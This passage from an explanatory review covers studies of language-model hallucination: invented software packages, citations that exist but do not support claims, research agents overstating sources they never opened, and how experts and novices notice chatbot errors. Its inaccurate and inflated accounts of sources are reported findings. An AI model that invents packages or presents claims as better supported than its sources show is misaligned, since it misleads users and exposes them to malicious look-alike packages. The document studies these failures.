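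A larger model can be worse at abstaining. When asked to define invented terms, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 failed to abstain 26% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter version 51%. Perhaps the names resembled more of what the larger model had learned, as in OpenAI's Māori example, but differences in later training could also explain the gap.

### Packages that don't exist

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) fits less well with the idea that models readily spot invented things. It tested 17 open models on 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some asked for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a package, a reusable library of code, that never existed. The models wrote ungrounded code for 54% of the requests and refused 31%. Most of the remaining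 answers sensibly corrected the request, for example by fixing a misspelled name.

The table shows how often models of different sizes produced ungrounded code. The last column covers only JavaScript and Rust packages, which the column before it also includes.

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible but nonexistent software | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
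| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Increasing model size helped much more with impossible tasks than with invented names. A theorem that rules out a task appears in many textbooks, but no text records that a particular package was never published. To detect an invented package name, a model would need to have learned roughly which packages exist.

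One request named the JavaScript package dotenv-vault-lite, which doesn't exist, and 16 of the 17 models treated it as real. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest, supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. Such answers can lead to broken code, and they are also a security risk because an attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malicious software.

Models were much better at catching a bad package name when it looked wrong. They fabricated in 14% of requests with a misspelled package name, compared with 94% of those with a correctly spelled, nonexistent JavaScript package. Results also varied with phrasing. Models wrote ungrounded code in 64% of requests that asked for an internal documentation example, against about 44% of casual questions and questions from learners. Each request had only one phrasing, so some of that gap may come from the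 tasks themselves.

A language model graded the answers, and its verdicts matched human labels in 94% of a sample of 138. The study included no closed models, so it can't show how often the leading commercial ones invent packages. A larger model didn't always do better. MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, treated only half of the 22 nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages as real, while the larger DeepSeek-V3.2 treated them all as real. MiniMax-M3 also sometimes used up its output allowance on reasoning and never answered, including on eight of the 91 solvable tasks that served as controls.

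### Familiar names

The three studies' results are most consistent if whether a model abstains depends on how familiar the question looks to it, not on whether the subject exists. The name dotenv-vault-lite starts with the name of a popular real package, dotenv, and ends in a common suffix. Jung and Gonen also built their invented terms from parts of real ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis", which joins a real drug to a real kind of disease. An invented painting by an invented artist may give a model less to work with. If so, invented things can also fall inside the dangerous middle zone.

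The studies also used different models and asked them for different things. Fan and colleagues tested commercial models from late 2025, whose developers may have trained them harder to decline. A model asked for code has a task to complete, and it can write most of the program correctly without knowing whether one package exists. Any of this could explain part of the difference. A better test, which none of the three studies ran, would give the same models real and invented names and separately vary how familiar the parts of each name are.

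If familiarity is what matters, specialists' questions are difficult for models. A microbiologist asking about an incubation time may name a well-known organism, a standard method and a real laboratory, with only the number being obscure. The question then looks familiar, and the model can produce a plausible answer. The added detail could help the model recall the number, but it could also make a guess more likely if the model hasn't learned it. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

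### Fewer errors, but no more answers

A model that gets better at declining questions it would answer wrongly makes fewer errors, even if it knows no more than before. OpenAI illustrates this with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The last two columns, calculated from the others, give points per 100 questions.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if an error costs one point |
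|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 |

The newer model made about a third as many errors but gave slightly fewer right answers. In every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more than the newer model and got two more right and 49 more wrong. The models may know different facts, so this is only a rough measure of what guessing adds, but it suggests that very few of the extra guesses were right.

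For someone working on a deep topic, the newer model is clearly safer, and its answers are more likely to be right (46% against 24% for the older model). But it gives them no more correct facts than the older model does. When it abstains, they can still save time by going straight to the literature.

Abstention has its own failures. The models in Jung and Gonen's study that declined most often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on common, real ones. Jung and Gonen also checked 64 replies in which models had abstained and found false or invented claims about related subjects in 17% of them. In the code study, 19% of the ungrounded answers included a warning that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, but still gave the code.

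A model with partial knowledge can also give a partial answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. A microbiologist might find it useful if the model said that such cultures usually need one to three days and that it doesn't know what this laboratory did. AA-Omniscience would give that answer no points, and a benchmark that marks answers only as right or wrong would probably mark it wrong.

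## Detailed answers, citations and web search

Even a well-known paper contains details that few other documents repeat. A model can therefore give its title, authors and year correctly but misreport what the researchers did or found.

Web search lets a model look up details instead of recalling them. Tests from 2026 suggest that search makes invented sources much rarer, but that models with search still often misstate what their sources contain.

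### Checking the source and the claim

Fan and colleagues compared little-known works with invented ones as part of their benchmark, *HALLUHARD*. The main part of the benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The model under test is instructed to cite a source for each factual claim.

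A grading system built on GPT-5-mini then picks out claims that cite a source, looks for the source, and reads its full text where it can. To limit the cost, the team used 100 opening questions in each of the first three subjects and checked five random claims per answer. A claim has a reference failure if the source doesn't exist or the citation gets its details wrong, and a content failure if the source doesn't fully support it. A claim with either failure counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time.

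Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the grader checks them for packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist. If it finds even one, it counts the whole answer as a hallucination. The table shows the rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 with thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
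| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved the average error rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by a little under a third for GPT-5.2. Most of the improvement was in research and medicine. Two of the rates rose with search, but the increases were small enough that they could be chance. Both models are about a year old, so the rates themselves are probably out of date.

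### Real papers, wrong contents

On the research questions, web search cut Opus 4.5's reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. The grader automatically records a content failure whenever the reference fails, so subtracting the reference failure rate from the content failure rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source correctly but go beyond what it supports. The last two columns below are calculated this way.

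| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Correct reference, unsupported claim | The same, as a share of claims with a correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.3% | 74% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.5% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 45.7% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 48% |

Nearly all of the fall in GPT-5.2's content failures with web search came from better references. With or without search, about 45% of its claims cited a real source that didn't fully support them. Someone who checked only whether the cited papers existed would see a large improvement but miss most of the remaining problems.

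Fan and colleagues think the gap between the two models probably comes from the sources each model chose. GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. Many of these are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Claude Opus more often cited encyclopedic pages, which it could read, so its lower rate may partly reflect shallower sources. An encyclopedia entry can fully support a general statement, but a microbiologist who needs a number from one experiment still has to find the paper.

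### How demanding citations raises the rate

GPT-5 with thinking had a hallucination rate of 1.1% on the LongFact concepts and 87.3% on these research questions. Both rates are per claim, and neither test allowed search. The tests differ in their questions and in what counts as a mistake. LongFact answers can leave out sources, but the research questions require the model to cite a particular work for each statement, so a true statement counts as a mistake if the model cites the wrong work.

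The grader is also strict. It failed one citation because the model gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. Another model response cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for advice on letting students struggle, and added sample questions for a physics class. The book supports the advice but doesn't contain the questions, so the whole claim failed. Human annotators accepted both citations. Still, the grader agreed with them on content for 88% of claims, and the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%, so strictness can't explain most of an 87% failure rate.

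How much such failures matter depends on the user. A student who wants to understand survival analysis loses little if a correct explanation cites the wrong textbook. A lawyer who copies a false citation into a court filing has a serious problem, even if the legal point is right.

Hallucination rates also rose over the three answers in every subject except programming. Between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in the first answer reappeared later, depending on the model, so part of the rise probably comes from models building on their own mistakes. Follow-up questions tend to be more specific, which could also raise the rate.

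Half of the research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. Comparing the two halves could have shown whether search helps as much with obscure work as with famous work, but Fan and colleagues don't report them separately. The comparison might not have revealed much anyway, because GPT-5-mini wrote the questions from the abstracts and some are general. One asks how survival analysis handles incomplete observations, which any textbook on the subject covers.

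The programming languages are a rough substitute. Without thinking or search, GPT-5's answers contained a hallucination 28.7% of the time for Python and 62.0% for Elixir, a much less widely used language. With thinking but no search, GPT-5.2 had rates of 30.0% and 35.0%. Search lowered these to 11.3% and 18.0% but didn't narrow the gap between the two languages.

### Legal research tools

Law firms had search tools of this kind before most chatbot users did. The tools retrieved documents from legal databases and passed them to a language model, and their suppliers made strong claims for them. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested the tools with more than 200 legal queries, most of which Fan and colleagues later reused. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often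 than GPT-4 did without such a database. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

These figures describe products from the first half of 2024, but the causes of the errors are more lasting. Search software mostly looks for text that resembles the question, while the legal force of a text depends on which court wrote it, when, and whether a later court overruled it. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion-law standard that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. An answer can be legally wrong even if its source exists and fully supports it, and *HALLUHARD*'s two checks might miss this kind of error. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging whether a source has enough authority to support the claim, since a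 blog post or a dissenting opinion lacks the authority of a statute.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found that rates of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them, though one case isn't enough to estimate how often the tool is wrong.

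In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. To test whether AI could catch such errors, they planted some in excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, found 84.4% of them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are right, was only 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

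### Meteorologists judge newer systems

Software graded most of these tests, and few studies have had specialists judge systems from the second half of 2026. One that did is *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI tools in July and August on the narrow subject of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Schultz had led a 2025 review of the subject based on 102 articles, so the team knew what the tools should find.

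To test reading separately from searching, the team gave all 102 articles to OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM. Each tool had to describe every article in a database and support each description with a quotation. Codex and Claude Code copied every quotation word for word, while NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101.

The tools were much worse at judging how an article used the term. All three recognised the 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume in depth, but they also classified many of the 84 that mention it only in passing as in-depth discussions. Claude Code made this mistake with 40% of the passing mentions, NotebookLM with 77% and Codex with 79%. A literature review built on those judgements would greatly exaggerate how much research exists, even though nearly every quotation was accurate.

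Each tool then wrote a synthesis of the literature. Schultz and a storm researcher who had not worked on the 2025 review scored the three texts without knowing which tool had written each one. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average scores for truthfulness ranged from 3.6 to 4.3. For insight, the outside researcher gave all three between 2.3 and 2.5, while Schultz gave between 3.2 and 4.2. The prompt may partly explain the low insight scores, because it had many rules against unsupported statements and didn't ask for interpretation.

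The syntheses contained brief mistakes that a meteorologist would consider basic. One text described a warm conveyor belt as bringing in cooler air. Another used the abbreviation for convective inhibition to mean a capping inversion, which is a different thing. NotebookLM wrote that there was "absolute consensus" on a point, although the prompt prohibited calling anything a consensus unless the articles showed one. It also attributed a sentence from a referee's comment on a manuscript to the published article.

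The study covered one topic, with one run per tool and two judges, which is too little to rank the tools. The judges gave the same score only 24% of the time and disagreed about which synthesis was best. Larger expert evaluations may not measure accuracy separately. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), PhD-level annotators rated 72 reports from six research agents on breadth, depth and overall quality, so a fluent report with errors could score well on all three.

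### Citing pages without opening them

Even when every source is real, an answer can claim more than the sources show. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. One report stated that a method of training models without pooling private data "fundamentally resolves" the problem of uneven data while "strictly preserving" privacy. Its sources showed that the method reduces both problems but does not eliminate them.

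The researchers had a language model search the pages each report cited for evidence for and against the report's main conclusions, then score each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant that the conclusion was materially overstated. Across four sets of questions, 25–27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol were scored as overstated, compared with 45–54% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% from Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, since a human annotator gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the scoring model had rated that way, but such errors are less likely to explain the differences between systems.

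One cause is that the systems rarely open the pages they cite. On one of the four sets, GPT-5.6 Luna, a lighter version of the model, opened 19% of its cited pages and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on short extracts in the search results, which often omit a study's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the same sources and told them to match their claims to the evidence. Together, these changes cut the share of overstated conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5, much more than either change did alone.

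Relying on extracts can also produce factual errors. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed since the models' training ended, such as who runs a company or which club a footballer plays for. Luna answered 23% of the open questions correctly without search and about 94% with it. But when asked in August whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, Luna ran one search and opened none of the 18 results. It said he was, citing an old article on PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March.

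In a controlled version with seven model set-ups, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page and 1.3% of the time when it opened a page and cited it. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of reading, because weaker models also tend to open fewer pages. However, a more direct test also showed a benefit. Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the researchers put the page in the prompt.

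A smaller model, qwen3-8b, still endorsed 8 of 49 outdated claims when given the page. Walters and colleagues examined the model's internals and found that in such failures it often favoured the new answer at an intermediate stage, then reverted to the old one in its final layers. What a model learned in training can therefore override a document it is given.

Invented links are already rare in everyday use. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that 1–2% of cited links were hallucinated. But at least 15–20% of the claims in answers that used search were not supported by any page the search returned. These claims probably came from the models' own recall, and they scored lowest for factual accuracy. They look the same as supported claims, and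 can appear even in an answer with several working links.

### What search can't supply

A search tool can only use sources it can access. In the Spanish plume study, Al Kalbani and colleagues also had five AI tools look for the 102 articles online. The best found 42, and together they named 57. The team then reran Codex and Claude Code with the same prompt after signing in to a university library. Codex found 82 articles, up from 42, and Claude Code found 79, up from 15.

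Subscriptions alone may not explain the gain, because signing in also got the tools past websites that had blocked them as bots. One publisher makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's requests. Many older articles in another journal exist online only as scanned images, so a text search can't find phrases in them. With the library login, Claude Code found 93% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 39% of those from before 2000.

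Many experts have this kind of access and most novices don't, so the same tool could do far better for a university meteorologist than for an amateur asking the same question. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about law, where people without subscriptions to commercial databases are at a disadvantage, as are AI systems.

The tests with changed facts show that very new knowledge is a smaller obstacle than it used to be, but someone has to publish it first. Some knowledge is never published. Magesh and colleagues note that if a legal question is new or unsettled, there may be no documents that answer it. In a laboratory, the reason for choosing one incubation time over another may be known only to the people who worked there.

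Search also can't correct a mistake that the literature repeats. One of the syntheses described the Spanish plume as warm, moist air, as several of the 102 articles do, but the original 1968 definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. The model had reported its sources correctly, and it took a specialist to notice the error in them.

Missing results are also hard to interpret. If a chatbot finds no published incubation time for a particular experiment, the user cannot tell whether nobody has reported one or the paper reporting it is behind a login or available only as a scan.

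## Who notices the errors

The everyday argument depends on experts noticing more of a chatbot's errors than novices do. The evidence mostly supports this, but experts also miss many errors, especially those accompanied by a convincing source. Some of their vigilance is a general readiness to disagree, which also leads them to reject correct answers.

### Detection and distrust

A user's detection rate is the share of a model's wrong answers that the user recognises as wrong. It means little without the false alarm rate, which is the share of right answers that the user rejects as wrong. A user who rejects every answer has a detection rate of 100% but gets no use from the model.

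Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers about microbiology, 80 of them right and 20 wrong, and three people decide which ones to believe.

| Reader | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Answers accepted | Wrong, as a share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 78 | 8% |
| Sceptical novice | 14 of 20 (70%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 38 | 16% |
| Trusting novice | 2 of 20 (10%) | 5 of 80 (6%) | 93 | 19% |

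The sceptical novice catches as many errors as the expert but rejects 48 right answers. A study that reported only detection rates would rank the two equally. The trusting and sceptical novices behave quite differently but are about equally poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell them apart (sensitivity) from the readiness to reject (the criterion). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to decisions made by language models, gives the usual formulas. With H for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate, they are:

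- sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 10% becomes −1.28. The expert's sensitivity is therefore 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.8, while both novices have a sensitivity of about 0.3. The criterion is −0.4 for the sceptical novice, 0.4 for the expert and 1.4 for the trusting novice. A higher criterion means the person needs more evidence before rejecting an answer.

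How likely an expert's objection is to be right also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the chatbot made only 5 mistakes in 100 answers, and the expert still rejected the same shares of wrong and right answers, the expert would reject 3.5 wrong answers and 9.5 right ones on average. Nearly three quarters of the objections would be mistaken. Experts who learned to distrust older models and still object as often may now be wrong most of the times they object.

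Experiments often record only how people respond to wrong answers, so they can't separate sensitivity to errors from general distrust. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists one study that measured responses to both wrong and correct answers, using a difficult quiz in which a chatbot gave a mix of the two.

### How non-specialists judge an answer

People who don't know a subject have to judge an answer largely by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States questions with a model's answers, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all now old. Some of the questions were multiple-choice and covered academic subjects, and the rest were trivia.

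The researchers scored each person by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. The models' internal confidence, which is the probability they assigned to their own answers, scored 75% to 78%. General trust in the models can't explain the difference, because adding ten points to every rating wouldn't change a person's score. The explanations didn't give readers much of the information contained in the models' internal confidence.

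Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only about half of them right. People would probably have overestimated less on an ordinary mix of questions.

In another experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the briefest. Chatbots tend to write at length. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared replies to questions about medication, and the chatbot's median reply had 186 words while the physicians'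 had 77.

Plain statements of doubt helped more. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low value, people distinguished right from wrong answers better. But their own answers didn't improve. They could tell an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who departed from the model's answer were right 33% of the time, on questions where the model was right 39% of the time. A microbiologist who spots a wrong answer can often correct it, while a novice usually has to look up the right one.

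Some answers are easy to check even for people who couldn't have produced them. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) asked participants, mostly non-experts, to judge whether answers from models released between 2020 and 2023 were correct. The participants could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more of the answers to those questions, even though the models made more mistakes on them. They reliably caught errors only in easy additions and many of the anagrams. Anyone can confirm that "ngiotuq" rearranges to "quoting" by comparing the letters, but checking which is the largest city within 98 kilometres of Altea requires a map and population figures.

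At the other extreme, outsiders can't settle some questions even with a search engine. GPQA, the larger set from which GPQA Diamond comes, has 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing, after spending an average of more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted web access. Specialists got 65% right, or 74% leaving out questions on which they later recognised their own mistakes. Neither group was checking a chatbot's answers, but someone who can't find the right answer in half an hour is unlikely to recognise a wrong one, and the specialists' scores suggest that they would miss a fair number too.

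Medical advice falls somewhere between these extremes. In *But it sounded confident*, participants largely agreed with one another about a chatbot's accurate advice, but their reactions to its inaccurate advice ranged from strong scepticism about some pieces to considerable agreement with others.

### The same mistakes at three levels of experience

The clearest comparison of experts and novices comes from radiology and didn't use a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

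| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups scored within three percentage points of each other. Experience made more difference when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists then misrated more than half of the mammograms. Researchers testing a tool that was nearly always right could therefore easily have concluded that experience hardly mattered.

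Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. They first described it in aviation. A fluent explanation from a chatbot might cause more of this bias than a bare rating does, but it also gives a specialist more statements to check, any of which might reveal the mistake. The mammogram experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

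The medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and doctors working outside their specialty agree with wrong AI output more often. It describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals in which accuracy was lower with wrong advice than with no advice. People defer more when an answer is harder to verify, so they would miss more errors on deep questions even if models answered those questions as well as shallow ones.

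There is much less direct evidence outside medicine. In the data-science experiment by Ma and colleagues, only experts noticed that their model was circular, but the groups were tiny, and most of the experts missed the flaw too.

People's confidence in their own expertise is a poor guide to whether they will notice a model's errors. Steyvers and colleagues compared participants who expected to get more than half of the questions on a topic right with those who expected to get fewer. For GPT-3.5's answers, the more confident group scored 60.0% at telling right answers from wrong ones and the less confident group 57.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Few of the participants can have been specialists, so the result is better evidence about confidence than about knowledge.

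### Right answers that specialists reject

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested specialists with a real language model. The 46 participants were physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answers and cited passages from CORA, a system that searched guidelines and a textbook and used the open model Llama-4 Scout to write its answers. The physicians could then revise their own answers, but they never learned whether an answer was right.

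The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. The table, based on the published counts, shows how many of the 736 decisions ended with the correct answer when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 467 of 473 | 31 of 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 110 of 171 | 0 of 44 |

CORA was right in 644 of the decisions, but the physician still ended with a wrong answer in 67 of those, a false alarm rate of about 10%. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physician ended with the right answer in 31 of them, or 34%. The detection rate was at least that high, because a physician could also have rejected CORA's answer and picked another wrong one.

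If the physicians had accepted every answer, they would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than they did. By using their own judgement, they avoided 31 of CORA's mistakes but lost 67 of its right answers. The questions were exam-style, many came from public test sets that the model may have seen in training, and the physicians had 20 to 30 minutes for the whole session. A specialist who can examine a patient has information that no exam question contains, and should have better reasons for rejecting an answer.

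*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier studies, mostly of other kinds of AI, that found the same tendency. Experts tended to rely on advice too little and novices too much. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Experts therefore seem to differ from novices in both sensitivity and criterion. They catch some errors because they know more and others because they object more often. Counting only the errors they catch overstates how well they distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice.

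### Convincing sources

The physicians in the CORA study also rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they rated no citation as supportive, but in only 8 of 23 cases if they rated at least one as supportive.

When CORA was right, physicians who had started with a wrong answer switched to the correct one 77% of the time if they saw a supporting citation and 34% of the time if they didn't. Relying on the citations was reasonable overall, since CORA was right more often when physicians judged that a citation supported its answer. This approach failed when the cited passage covered the right disease or drug but didn't establish the answer.

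The figures on resisting wrong answers are rough because they are based on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who were already persuaded by an answer may have rated its sources more generously, in which case their trust would be partly a cause of the rating instead of a result of it.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found a more encouraging effect. In its experiments, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Contradictions within an explanation also made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. The two studies can be reconciled, because a source helps a reader reject a wrong answer when the source visibly fails to support it, and the physicians were very good at rejecting answers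 in that situation.

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan and colleagues found that search removed most invented references, but many claims still cited a real work that didn't fully support them. If the CORA results hold more generally, specialists are worst at resisting these remaining errors.

### Trained users and wrong advice

Knowing how chatbots fail doesn't seem to fully protect people from their errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate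 errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read a flawed recommendation was probably larger.

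Every physician in the trial had taken the training, so its results can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done. The trial also compared wrong advice with right advice, so the physicians who received flawed recommendations may have scored no lower than they would have without a chatbot.

### Neighbouring fields and fine details

Experts can lose their advantage just outside their specialty. The non-experts who struggled with GPQA were highly skilled, and doctors outside their specialty accept wrong AI output more often. Yet professionals regularly use chatbots for work outside their field, as Chin and Richmond found with people in legal jobs. A tax lawyer who asks about patent law knows the vocabulary, so may feel better able to judge the answer than a layperson, without knowing the rules needed to spot a mistake.

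Professionals sometimes miss errors in their own field too. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that lawyers, and not only people representing themselves, have submitted court filings with fabricated citations. These filings don't show how often lawyers catch fabricated citations, because courts never see the ones that lawyers spot and delete. Many of the lawyers who were caught may never have read the citations closely enough for their expertise to matter.

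Even careful experts have trouble noticing fluent errors in fine detail. A reader has to know both terms and read attentively to catch the mix-up of convective inhibition and a capping inversion in the meteorology study by Al Kalbani and colleagues. The two specialists in that study seldom gave the same score, so which errors are noticed may depend a good deal on which expert is reading.

How many errors experts notice also depends on why they are using the system. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) describes domain experts who deliberately probed a system for mistakes. One tested whether the system's information came from a paper's main text or its figures, and opened the paper to see whether the system had cited the right sections. A microbiologist reading a summary to plan the next experiment would probably catch fewer mistakes,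 because their attention is on the experiment.

Recognising that a chatbot wrote something is much easier than finding its errors. In the study of medication questions, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each identified at least 69 of 70 chatbot replies as AI-generated, possibly because of the replies' length. Recognising AI-generated text doesn't necessarily make laypeople more cautious. Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, found that laypeople could tell a language model's legal advice from a lawyer's at better than chance, but still favoured the model's advice.

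### Gell-Mann amnesia

Experts with Gell-Mann amnesia catch errors in their own field but don't become more careful when reading about other fields. Michael Crichton coined the term for newspaper readers who did this. According to Nielsen, the name came from a conversation Crichton had with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, and Crichton joked that a famous name would make the effect seem more important.

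Nobody seems to have tested directly for Gell-Mann amnesia with chatbots. A good test might give one group of microbiologists chatbot answers about microbiology that contain errors, give another group answers without errors, and then measure how far each group trusts the chatbot's answers about law. Those who caught errors would be showing Gell-Mann amnesia if they trusted the legal answers as much as those who had seen none.

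The closest experiment, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), concerns trust over repeated conversations. People answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In one version, with 420 psychology students, some students discussed each question with a language model, and others saw only a one-line hint. On the first four questions, the model argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. The last question was one the student had answered correctly with great confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer.

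Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67% gave up their correct final answer when the model had previously been right four times, compared with 21% when it had been wrong four times. Without that feedback, the model's record made no clear difference, as 38% gave up their answer with the consistently right model and 48% with the consistently wrong one.

When the model disagreed with the students who got no feedback during the first four conversations, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. They resisted many of the false arguments but didn't trust the model any less afterwards. This resembles Gell-Mann amnesia, except that the students weren't moving from a subject they knew well to one they didn't. The model had also been instructed to argue for the false answers, so it misled the students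 more persistently than most users will experience.

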